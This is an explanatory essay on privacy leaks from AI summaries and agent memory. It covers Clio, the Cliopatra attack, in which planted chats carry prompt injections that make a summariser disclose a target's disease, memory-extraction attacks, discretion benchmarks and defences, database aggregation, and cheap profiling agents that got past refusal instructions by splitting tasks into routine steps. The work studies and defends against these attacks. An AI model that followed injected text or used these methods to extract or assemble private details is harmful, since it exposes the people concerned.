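A summary of many texts can reveal a fact about a single person if it quotes its sources, though it should be safer than a summary of one text because it doesn't have to include any such fact. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured this by planting *canaries*, marked strings whose spread can be traced, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. The canaries included invented email addresses and phone numbers. A program clustered the conversations by topic and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had at least one in their description.

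Those descriptions exposed only 51 of 1,835 planted instances, or 2.8%, but in real data each would have been a person's contact details. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or another canary. These steps removed all the canaries, along with 22 of the 54 clusters. However, the filter searched for the same patterns Mehta had planted, so it would have missed a developer described by home town and the date of a post.

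Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has a language model describe conversations instead of quoting them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed it to show what people use Claude for without anyone having to read their chats. It has four stages:

1. Claude reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two. Its instructions tell it to omit names, places, contact details and other proper nouns. This should stop direct identifiers at the start.
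2. Clio embeds these descriptions and groups similar ones into clusters. It drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts, so that no cluster describes one person or a handful. Counting accounts matters because one person may have dozens of chats about the same illness.
3. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in a cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary of what they have in common. This should leave behind details that belong to only one chat.
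4. Claude grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people. This should catch whatever the other stages missed.

Tamkin and colleagues used the grader to measure how well this worked on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. The grader was right on 98% of the 1,237 examples in a separate test.

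Any private detail the grader fails to recognise counts as a success, so these results are only as reliable as the grader. The private examples in the grader's test were ordinary cluster summaries with invented details inserted, such as names, addresses and financial information. Those are easier to recognise than a revealing combination of age, town and illness. Tamkin and colleagues rely on one stage catching what another misses, and do not claim a mathematical guarantee. They warn that this approach could fail if several stages miss the same things.

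### Names that models overlook

More than one stage of processing can miss a person's name when it looks like another word. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir, a Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to pick out the personal details. The models recognised nearly all of 200 popular American first names but missed about 20% to 40% more of the unusual ones. GPT-5 found only 12% of the names that resemble minerals.

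The texts are deliberately hard. The 204 people surveyed recognised only about two thirds of a set of names that models often got wrong. Newer models also do better. But the errors mainly affect people with uncommon names, who are also the easiest to find once their name is revealed.

Pham and colleagues then tested two of Clio's stages, the description of each chat and the grading. When a user asked for help rewording a text, an unusual name in the text appeared in the description 3.92% of the time. When the user also asked for the name to stay as written, this rose to 18.20%. The user meant that request for the assistant, but the model describing the chat sometimes followed it too. For popular names, the request made no difference.

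The grader also scored the unusual names that got through more leniently. Descriptions containing a popular name averaged 1.36, while those containing a mineral-like name averaged 3.35, which is high enough to pass. The 18.20% applies to descriptions of single chats, and Claude's summary of the whole cluster would normally leave out a name that appeared in one of them. Pham and colleagues also point out that Clio's published instructions for writing cluster summaries do not include one to omit private information, although Tamkin and colleagues say they do.

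### An attacker who supplies the crowd

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack that gets past all four stages. The attacker knows a particular person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend, and wants to find out which disease that person discussed with an AI assistant. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size, and can read the published cluster summaries but not anyone else's chats. To make success easy to measure, the researchers also gave the attacker a list of possible diseases.

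The attacker plants chats about a patient with the target's age, gender and symptom. If a cluster needs 50 chats, they plant 49, and the target's chat may become the fiftieth. If it does not, Clio drops the cluster as too small. The planted chats also contain *prompt injections*, text that a model should treat as data but follows as instructions. These make the model keep the attacker's wording in the descriptions and include the target's medical history in the cluster summary. The planted chats contain no medical history, so any disease in the summary ought to be the target's. The attacker finds the summary by searching for the details they already know.

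Annamalai and colleagues ran this attack on their own copy of Clio rather than the live system. They used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added medical chats that a model had written from synthetic patient records. They attacked 100 of these medical chats, one at a time, with Clio running on models from four families. The table shows the results for a cautious attacker, who names a disease only when the expected summary appears.

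| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted cluster | Attacker named a disease | Named disease was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The 65% figure comes from Qwen, whereas Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude, the attack exposed only 17% of people, but the attacker could be sure about each of them. A model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right about only 24% of the same people.

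The stage that describes each chat let private details through before the attacker did anything. With Claude, 49% of the descriptions of target chats included the disease and 53% included the person's gender. Stricter instructions might reduce this, but a description of a medical question is not much use without the illness. In a second experiment, the secret was a web service access key that the user had asked to appear exactly as written. The attack recovered 56 of 100 keys, and in the other 44 cases the description did not contain the key.

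The minimum cluster size failed because it only works when the chats in a cluster come from unrelated people. Here one person supplied 49 of the 50 chats and could spread them over several accounts. That also stopped the cluster summary from hiding the details of individual chats. Claude normally reports what many chats have in common, but this cluster held only one medical history, and the planted text contained instructions to report it.

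The grader failed to flag any of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted the right disease. None scored 1 or 2, and more than half scored 5. Its stated reasons were that the summaries had no names and that the ages, genders and illnesses were common. These scores are fair by the grader's own scale, since many 47-year-old men have had lung cancer. But the danger comes from what the attacker already knows, as with Terry Gross's height, and the grader is given only the summary.

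The attack is much weaker on larger collections, because there are more clusters that could contain the target's chat. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The diseases it identified were still always correct.

### What the audit tested

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk but commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice. It said it was looking at better filtering of the descriptions and summaries, and at restricting access to Clio.

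In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* announced that the company had begun to open the system to outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only cluster summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff read every cluster summary before sharing it. Anthropic also gave the summaries to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Partly for that reason, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

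The auditors worked from finished summaries, so they could not plant chats in the source data. Anthropic considered planted chats separately and judged them possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant chats or what question Claude would answer about them. The chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers.

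Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, since an outside researcher, or a friend of one, would know the study's design in advance. They also note that Anthropic's report on misuse describes people sending Claude very large numbers of automated messages. Human reviewers may not help much, because in another version of the attack the summaries appeared to be about a research paper on the disease, and at most 15% of them mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms.

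*Cliopatra* is right that the audit does not cover planted chats, and Anthropic's point about secrecy does not apply to a researcher who wrote the question. Random sampling is a better defence. If a study samples one chat in a hundred, the attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, which is feasible with automated accounts. But the target's chat also has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sampled, and the attacker cannot change that. The success rates in *Cliopatra* all assume that the target's chat is in the sample. An attacker who would accept any victim from a long list would have better odds, though the researchers have not tested an attack on many people at once.

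On this evidence, a stranger who reads the published summaries is very unlikely to learn anything about a particular user, though a determined insider might occasionally do so. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that testing has confirmed that Clio's outputs contain "no identifiable private information", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A company that needs a stronger guarantee could use a redesign such as Urania, which applies differential privacy but loses some useful detail.

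### One label for the description, another for the cluster

Even with names removed, a summary of a single document should keep the document's sensitivity label unless someone has checked what the remaining details reveal together. A lower label is easier to justify for a summary of many documents, but not from the wording alone, because a summary about fifty real people may be identical to one about a single real person and 49 fake ones. Whoever sets the label has to know how many independent people the texts came from and whether an outsider could have added to them.

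When Anthropic runs Clio, it keeps the descriptions of individual chats in a restricted environment with the chats, and only the cluster summaries leave it. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people breaking its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy grading so that it can find small groups and trace them to their accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that only a small number of authorised staff may see those results.

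## What does an agent's memory give away in later sessions?

Much of an agent's memory consists of summaries. Unlike Clio's cluster summaries, they describe one person or a small group, and the agent later reads them during other tasks, perhaps with other people present.

### How a conversation becomes a memory

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to help her write to her manager. She needs Tuesday mornings off for dialysis and has not told her colleagues. After the conversation, a language model condenses it into notes, including "Priya has dialysis on Tuesday mornings". The system stores each note with its embedding, which is as vulnerable to inversion as that of any other short text. Weeks later, a colleague asks the same assistant in a group chat to find a time for a team meeting. The system may well retrieve the dialysis note because it is about Tuesday mornings.

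Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolated but Exposed* that results from outside tools also trigger retrieval, so a calendar entry can bring up a memory just as a user's question can. Products differ in what they store and fetch. Mem0 extracts short facts and updates older ones, while HippoRAG 2 returns whole passages word for word. Other assistants don't search, and instead start each conversation with a list of everything they remember about the user.

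The note about Priya loses part of its context at each stage. Condensing the conversation into a note drops her remark about her colleagues and the conversation's purpose, which was a letter to her manager. The conversation's sensitivity label is also lost unless the system copies it to the note. A search that ranks notes only by similarity does not account for who is present. Many systems also *consolidate* memories by merging related notes, and a merged note may no longer show what Priya said to whom.

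An agent can also keep a memory after the user withdraws permission. In *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) had users ask in ordinary language for 100 facts to be deleted. Their own prototype, MilaMem, stopped revealing 47 of them, a system called Letta stopped revealing 19, and the other three systems stopped revealing none. The comparison puts some products at a disadvantage. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its number, but the test did not use that function. Even MilaMem only hides the deleted fact from searches and keeps the original in a log.

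### Extracting memories on purpose

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduces *MEXTRA*, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access, and tests it on two GPT-4o agents. One answers clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shops online. Each agent's memory held 200 past requests. With 30 prompts, the attack extracted 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

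More than 80% of the prompts made the agent reveal every request it had retrieved, so the model provided little protection once a record reached it. The main limit on the attack was that different prompts often retrieved the same records.

If each user has a separate memory, an attacker can search only their own records. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 all separate memories this way. But an agent may still disclose a user's information to the outside tools it uses. When it books a medical appointment, for instance, it may pass health conditions from the user's memory to the booking service.

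Gao and colleagues simulated a malicious tool that extracts records from an agent's memory. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and its memory held 200 records from medical consultations. The attack extracted 80% of them when users called on the tool in 200 requests, 47% with 20 requests and 14% with one. With a memory system that summarises records and controls retrieval more tightly, it still extracted 55% with 200 requests and 30.5% with 20.

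Both teams attacked research agents with small memories, so the percentages may not hold for commercial assistants. The weakness in separate memories is more general, because it can arise whenever an agent uses remembered information to fill in a request to an outside service.

An attacker may be able to learn about an agent's memory without seeing its text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites an attack that uses about thirty ordinary questions to find out whether a record is in a data store. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes how an observer can sometimes infer from routine text that a model has read a particular memory, such as one about a pregnancy, even if the text never mentions the pregnancy. Filtering replies for the word "pregnant" would not prevent this leak.

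### True memories in the wrong setting

Memories can also leak when nobody is trying to extract them. The assistant might tell Priya's colleagues that she is unavailable on Tuesday mornings because of dialysis. The statement is true and relevant, but Priya did not mean to share it with them.

Most research on such leaks uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone gave that information. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may appropriately share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which they share it.

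A label for agent memory has to record who may receive a fact and for what purpose. Priya's doctor needs to know about her dialysis but not her salary, and her bank needs the reverse, so neither fact is simply more sensitive than the other. Ranked sensitivity labels can't express this, because someone cleared for Restricted material may usually read Internal material too.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such limits. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, about matters such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. A model received all of one person's facts as memories and wrote messages on that person's behalf, for example to a landlord or an employer. Each person had about 46 such tasks. On average, a task required about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share.

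GPT-5 labelled which facts belonged in which message. It answered as three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. This leaves out borderline cases, but the labels still came from one of the tested models.

The main measure is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a message where they don't belong. Small risks add up under this measure. If a model has probability p of revealing a fact on each of n independent occasions, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once is:

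1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is 33% after 40 messages and 87% after 200. GPT-5's measured leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised it to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts in response to identical prompts. A user who finds no leak in one message therefore has little evidence that the next one is safe.

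The other models, all from 2025 or earlier, had rates between 14.8% for GPT-4o and 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B over five runs. GPT-4o's low rate is less impressive than it looks because the model also included only 44% of the facts the messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

Some of the leaks could do harm. One message gave a landlord the date a nurse's licence was suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. Others were merely odd, such as a loan application that mentioned the applicant's weight loss. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14% of those it should not have had.

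These percentages accumulate over many messages, so they are much higher than the share of messages that contain a given fact. They may also miss some leaks, because the model that judged the messages counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. A hint that let the landlord guess at the suspension would not have counted.

### Asking for discretion, and training it

The simplest defense against these leaks is to tell the model to keep private matters private. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three such instructions on GPT-5. The stricter ones reduced leaks but also made the model leave more necessary facts out of its messages. Letting a model reason before answering worked better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B leaked less than the non-reasoning version and included almost as many necessary facts.

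Developers can also train a model to be discreet. *It Takes Two* (2026) states the goal precisely. Let A be the facts that a task T allows, D the facts it does not allow and y the model's reply. A perfectly discreet model would complete the task and satisfy:

P(y | A, D, T) = P(y | A, T)

Under this requirement, reading the disallowed facts would not change how likely any reply is. This is stricter than never stating the facts, because it would also stop an observer from inferring from the replies that the model had read about a pregnancy.

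The paper's training method, SELFCI, has the model explain why each fact in an example should or should not appear in the reply. One copy of the model receives the reasons for sharing, and another receives the reasons for withholding. Training moves the model towards replies to which both copies assign a high probability. After 48 tasks on CIMemories, a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had leaked about 26% of the facts without this training and about 21% with ordinary reinforcement learning. With SELFCI, the figure stayed below 5%.

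On the method's own test set, the model's score for including necessary facts barely changed, from 66% to 64%, so it didn't reduce leaks simply by saying less in general. Leaks fell much less on PrivacyLens, a test in which agents use tools, where the rate went from 57% to 47%. The researchers checked only final replies, so they would have missed private facts that the model sent to a tool or wrote into another memory.

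Later training can make a model less discreet. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever emails and files would help, without asking first. None of the examples contained a privacy violation. The models' accuracy at judging what to share fell by a relative average of 70% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. Training on the same tasks with an assistant that asked permission had almost no effect.

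In a second experiment, the researchers trained two models on ordinary customer-support or empathetic conversations. Accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 17% to 24%, while scores on a general safety test changed by at most 2%. A company that customises its assistant could therefore make it worse at protecting private information and not notice unless it tests for privacy separately.

### Checking memories before the agent reads them

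Another approach is to withhold unsuitable memories from the agent. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues argue that the memory system should do this. Memories outlast the agents that wrote them, and one person may let several agents use the same memory, so if the system relied on the agents, the information would be only as safe as the least careful agent. An agent is also a poor judge of whether it should use information that would help it finish its task.

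They tested this on 729 tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a message using stored personal details. Labels in the data marked which details the recipient should and should not receive. The table gives percentages.

| Memory system | Disallowed details leaked | Allowed details included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
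| Recent history, word for word | 50.8 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 29.1 |
| Mem0 | 50.2 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| Letta | 45.5 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 23.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 26.8 |
| MilaMem | 35.3 | 63.1 | 74.9 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 16.7 | 57.5 | 70.1 | 46.0 |

On the strictest measure (the last column), the agent did better with no memory than with any ordinary memory system. Memory made its messages more helpful, but most of the helpful messages also leaked something.

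The *recall policy* in the last row is an instruction to a second language model, which checks each retrieved memory before the agent sees it and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it. MilaMem alone already leaked less than the other systems but also supplied fewer of the allowed details. Adding the policy cut its leak rate by more than half and reduced its share of helpful messages by 4.8 percentage points.

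For most users that would be a good trade-off, but 32% of the tasks still contained at least one leak. The policy depends on a model's judgement and can only pass on or withhold a whole memory. If one note records that Priya is away on Tuesday mornings and why, the agent gets both facts or neither.

Simpler filters did worse in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. Fetching only memories very similar to the question cut the rate from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Grouping memories under headings such as "health" and "finance", while keeping them all, reduced the rate by 8.8 percentage points on average without making answers less helpful. A similarity search can't replace a privacy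 check, because a private fact may be very similar to the question, as Priya's dialysis is to a question about Tuesday mornings.

### Agents that several people share

In a workplace, one agent may serve a whole team, so a memory can reach the wrong colleague even if it never leaves the company. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 scenarios about such teams, in settings that include hospitals and IT departments. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may know it. Both labels are necessary because a manager's scheduling tool may need a fact that the manager's other staff should never see.

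The researchers compared one agent shared by the whole team with setups where each person had their own agent and the agents exchanged messages. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and gave them strict instructions to protect privacy. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed. These figures overstate how often information leaked, because a run also failed if the agents missed a fact they needed, and a single shared agent always failed because every user had access to it. But even the best setup exposed about 10% of the facts that a person was not supposed to see.

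In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and one agent per person, giving each agent a private memory and all of them a shared one moved leaks from messages to memory. The agents collected more of the facts they needed and sent each other fewer inappropriate ones. However, the share of facts exposed to the wrong person rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%, because the agents wrote them into memory that others could read. Someone who checked only the messages would have wrongly concluded that memory improved privacy.

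The models rarely shared facts unrelated to the task. A single agent on GPT-5.6 Sol revealed 0.2% of those, but it revealed 36% of the private details attached to a fact that the task needed. In one kind of scenario, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Leaks fell substantially when the researchers supplied a version of the fact without the private detail and marked what was private, though in practice someone would have to do that separation first.

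### Matching the audience

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a check that does not depend on a model's judgement. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. Before the agent replies, the system looks up who is in the current conversation and admits a memory m only if:

V ⊆ Aud(m)

Here V is the set of people who will see the reply, and Aud(m) is the memory's original audience. The assistant can use a memory only if everyone in V is also in Aud(m). Priya told the assistant about her dialysis in private, so that memory's audience is Priya alone, and the assistant cannot retrieve it in the group chat. A fact from the group chat can come up later when the assistant talks to one of the chat's members. When Priya is alone with her assistant, it can use all of its memories. If the assistant can't tell who is present, it uses only public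 memories.

In the group chat, the model never receives the dialysis note, so no question can extract it from the model's input and the reply can't reveal it, even indirectly. The rule satisfies SELFCI's equation for that note without training. Filtering the reply afterwards is weaker, because the note may already have influenced the wording. Liu's system also gives the same "not found" response whether a memory is missing or off limits, so a user can't learn from the response that it exists.

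Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden memory reached the model. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design and does not measure success against attackers. The test is still a useful check that the software applies the rule correctly. The guarantee holds only if the system knows who is in the conversation and records the right audience when it writes the memory.

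The rule's main weakness is that it accounts for the audience but not the purpose. If Priya is alone with her assistant and asks it to write to her landlord, the rule admits every memory, including the dialysis note. CIMemories tests this situation. Treating the landlord as part of the audience would not solve the problem, because he was not present for any of her earlier private conversations, and the assistant would lose even the facts he needs. For such messages, the memory system still needs something like the recall policy in *HEAMS*, and Priya should read the draft before it is sent.

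It therefore makes sense to run the audience check first and have a model judge only purpose. Instructions and training can reduce the leaks that remain, but neither is reliable enough to replace a check that keeps the memory out of the model's input.

Merged notes are harder to handle. One of Liu's memory stores keeps a running summary of each person or thing. A summary may draw on conversations with different audiences, but the store doesn't record which conversation each fact came from. The system therefore can't check the summary fact by fact, so it withholds all of it from everyone except the assistant's owner. A system that recorded the sources could limit each summary to the people who were present for all of them, much as the highest-label rule would. But that group can only stay the same or shrink as the summary absorbs more conversations, and it may soon include only the owner.

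## When do harmless pieces add up to something sensitive?

The highest-label rule can give a merged note a stricter label than most of its contents need. It can also give a label that is too lenient. If every input is Public, the rule makes the output Public, even when the inputs together reveal something that should be secret.

### Three Public tables

Suppose an online pharmacy publishes three tables. One lists the winners of a prize draw by name and customer number.

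| Customer number | Name |
|---|---|
| 4071 | Elena Marsh |
| 4072 | Tom Okafor |

Another is a purchase log for market researchers, with customer numbers instead of names.

| Customer number | Purchase |
|---|---|
| 4071 | Sun cream |
| 4072 | Glucose test strips |

The last is a product guide.

| Product | Usual reason for buying it |
|---|---|
| Sun cream | Sunny weather |
| Glucose test strips | Diabetes |

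Customer 4072 is Tom Okafor, customer 4072 bought glucose test strips, and most people who buy those have diabetes. Tom therefore probably has diabetes, although no single table links him to the illness. The highest-label rule gives this conclusion the label

max(Public, Public, Public) = Public

The pharmacy would treat a named customer's illness as Confidential, so the rule's label is too low.

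The data-processing inequality still holds, because anyone who can read all three tables could already work out Tom's illness. The pharmacy mislabelled the tables because it looked at each one separately. Labelling the conclusion Confidential would stop the pharmacy's own assistant from spreading it, but other people could still combine the tables. To protect Tom, the pharmacy has to restrict the prize list or the purchase log. Restricting the product guide would achieve little, because most people know what glucose test strips are for.

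Database researchers studied this problem long before large language models. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes a formal test by T. Y. Lin. A set of items has an aggregation problem if its true sensitivity differs from the highest label among its members. Lin's remedy is to list the dangerous sets and restrict at least one item in each. If the dangerous sets are {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}, restricting only A and F is enough, because every set contains at least one of them. Restricting C and F would also work, so the owner can leave whichever of A and C is more useful unrestricted.

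Su (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, considered databases in which some attributes determine others, and proved that preventing such deductions with the least loss of information is NP-complete. The known exact methods can therefore become too slow to use as the database grows. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to know which sets are dangerous before Lin's method can start.

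### The phone book

Much of this research concerned *multilevel databases*, which hold data at several levels of secrecy and show users only what they have clearance for. Researchers distinguished two problems in them. In the *inference problem*, a user deduces a secret from data they are allowed to see. In the *aggregation problem*, the owner has decided that a collection is more secret than any item in it.

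*Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, gives the example of an office called XYZ, which had a secret specialty and a cover story that it dealt with "language". A database gave users without clearance the office's real phone number, which the classification guide allowed. Those users could use the number to identify people who probably worked there, look up their specialties and infer what the office did.

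The classic example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's phone book. Each entry is unclassified because staff need to give out their numbers, but the whole book is classified. Dorothy Denning separated cases like this from those where the link between two kinds of data is sensitive. Sushil Jajodia's paper in Burns's *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993) illustrates such a link with a list of employees and a list of salaries. Both lists can be unclassified because the secret is who earns what.

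A secret link is easy to describe, but it is less clear what the agency's phone book reveals. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency wants to hide its total size, the size of each unit or the names of people with special skills. They contrast this with a list of failed circuits in a communications network, where the owner can name the fact that needs protection. An enemy learns little from one failure, but the full list may show where one more would bring the network down.

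Some rules classify a collection by the number of records in it. Victoria Ashby found classification guides for US Army systems under which up to five records were unclassified and more than five were secret. According to the workshop summary in Burns, some participants objected that the real secret was whatever a reader could infer from the records. Catherine Meadows went further and argued that rules based on quantity are fundamentally unsound.

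The objection to a fixed limit on the number of records each person can have is persuasive. Two people who have five records each can pool them to get ten, and five records about combat units may reveal more than fifty about kitchens. A limit is easy to enforce, but it is at best a rough substitute for specifying which fact is secret.

### Hidden links and query histories

When the secret is a link, the remedy is to store the link separately and label it. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel give an example in their paper in Burns's collection, with employees' names in one unclassified table, salaries in another, and a secret third table that records which salary belongs to whom. The pharmacy could similarly replace the customer numbers in its purchase log with order numbers and keep a Confidential table that matches orders to customers. The highest-label rule would then work again,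 because a program would have to read the Confidential table to join the names to the purchases. But the protection fails if the two Public tables share another detail that identifies people, such as a delivery address.

The phone book has no separate link to hide, but the agency could divide the book. If 1,000 entries are harmless in groups of up to 300, it can split them into ten blocks of 100 and let each employee see three. However, employees can't get numbers they need from other blocks, and two employees could pool their blocks. The agency could also keep the whole book secret and release single numbers on request, as a telephone operator does. The operator can check that a caller has a reason to ask, but this becomes impractical when there are many requests.

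A system can also remember what it has already told each user. *Secure Databases* (1979) noted that even systems that track the source of all their information had "no notion of a history of information already given out". *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposed a way to add one. The owner names the secrets and limits how much of each a user may learn. The system then counts the different records each user has seen. It also counts equivalent requests. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a list of the division's staff counts toward the limit for the building's staff.

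The method worked only for databases with a single table. More generally, using query histories takes a lot of resources and fails when users collude, according to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. Aggregation can also happen outside the database, for instance when people talk to each other.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which carries labels along with data, for a builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism, partly because it covers leaks that build up over several steps. This is good advice if one of the steps involves data already labelled sensitive, such as the pharmacy's Confidential table of orders. But if all the inputs are Public, a system can carry every label correctly and still produce a sentence about Tom's diabetes that is labelled Public. To catch that, the system also needs a rule about combining those inputs.

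### Agents that each hold one table

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested whether language models could notice such combinations on their own. The researchers wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one harmless table. Each agent knew what kind of table the others had but not its contents. A questioner asked the agents for information one at a time and combined their answers to reach a conclusion, which was sensitive in some scenarios and legitimate in others.

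In one scenario, the questioner wanted to know who had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense. One table linked employee numbers to flights, and others linked them to payments, names and approvals. When no special defence was in place, the questioner combined this information and identified an employee in marketing who had used a company voucher.

The researchers compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about the request and its own table. Other versions also told the agent which combination was dangerous, or showed it the earlier questions. In a more elaborate defence, the agent considered what the questioner was trying to find out. In another, one agent voted several times on whether to answer. In the last, the agents shared their histories and all voted, and a single vote could block the answer. The results table gives the percentage of sensitive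 attempts that failed and then the percentage of legitimate ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also told the dangerous combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also shown earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aim | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
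| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have given Qwen and Gemini no protection. Sensitive attempts succeeded as often as legitimate ones, 68.9% of the time with Qwen and 65.9% with Gemini, so most of the apparent blocks may have been ordinary failures to complete the task.

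Reasoning about the questioner's aim stopped most attacks, but with Qwen and Gemini it also lowered the rate of legitimate successes by 12 to 13 percentage points. Voting by all the agents stopped slightly fewer attacks and caused no such drop compared with plain reasoning. No defence did well on both counts. The best score was 61.8% on the strictest measure, which pairs a sensitive scenario with a legitimate one and requires the right result in both.

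The experiment made the attack easier than usual by giving the questioner a correct plan of which facts to collect and from whom, so the leak rates are closer to a worst case. But it also made the defence easier. The agents that reasoned about aims or voted together received a description of the dangerous combination, and there was only one questioner to watch. In a real company, working out which combinations are dangerous may be the hardest part, and two colleagues could divide the questions between them. GPT-5's 92.1% shows that a capable model can use such a description well, but not that it would have found the danger without one.

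### What it costs to combine public traces

Combining scattered information used to be slow, which helped the older remedies work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how much of that protection remains. They built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation, searches the web repeatedly and assembles a profile. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, for less than $3. Checkers confirmed 93% of the facts.

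Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found only 15 facts, but all of them were correct. The agent's average profile contained about seven errors, which could themselves harm someone an employer or stalker looked up.

Computer scientists leave an unusual number of public traces, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds. This time the agent ran on GPT-4.1. It took about six minutes per person and found about 68 facts, 92% of which the volunteers judged accurate.

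Some of the facts did not appear in any single source. One volunteer had posted on social media from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent inferred the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that all three were right. No single post was sensitive, so checking each one before publication would have let them all through.

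Chen and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. The models almost never refused, because the agent split its work into routine steps such as scoring and extracting text. Hiding text on a target's web page to confuse the agent worked at most 0.23% of the time.

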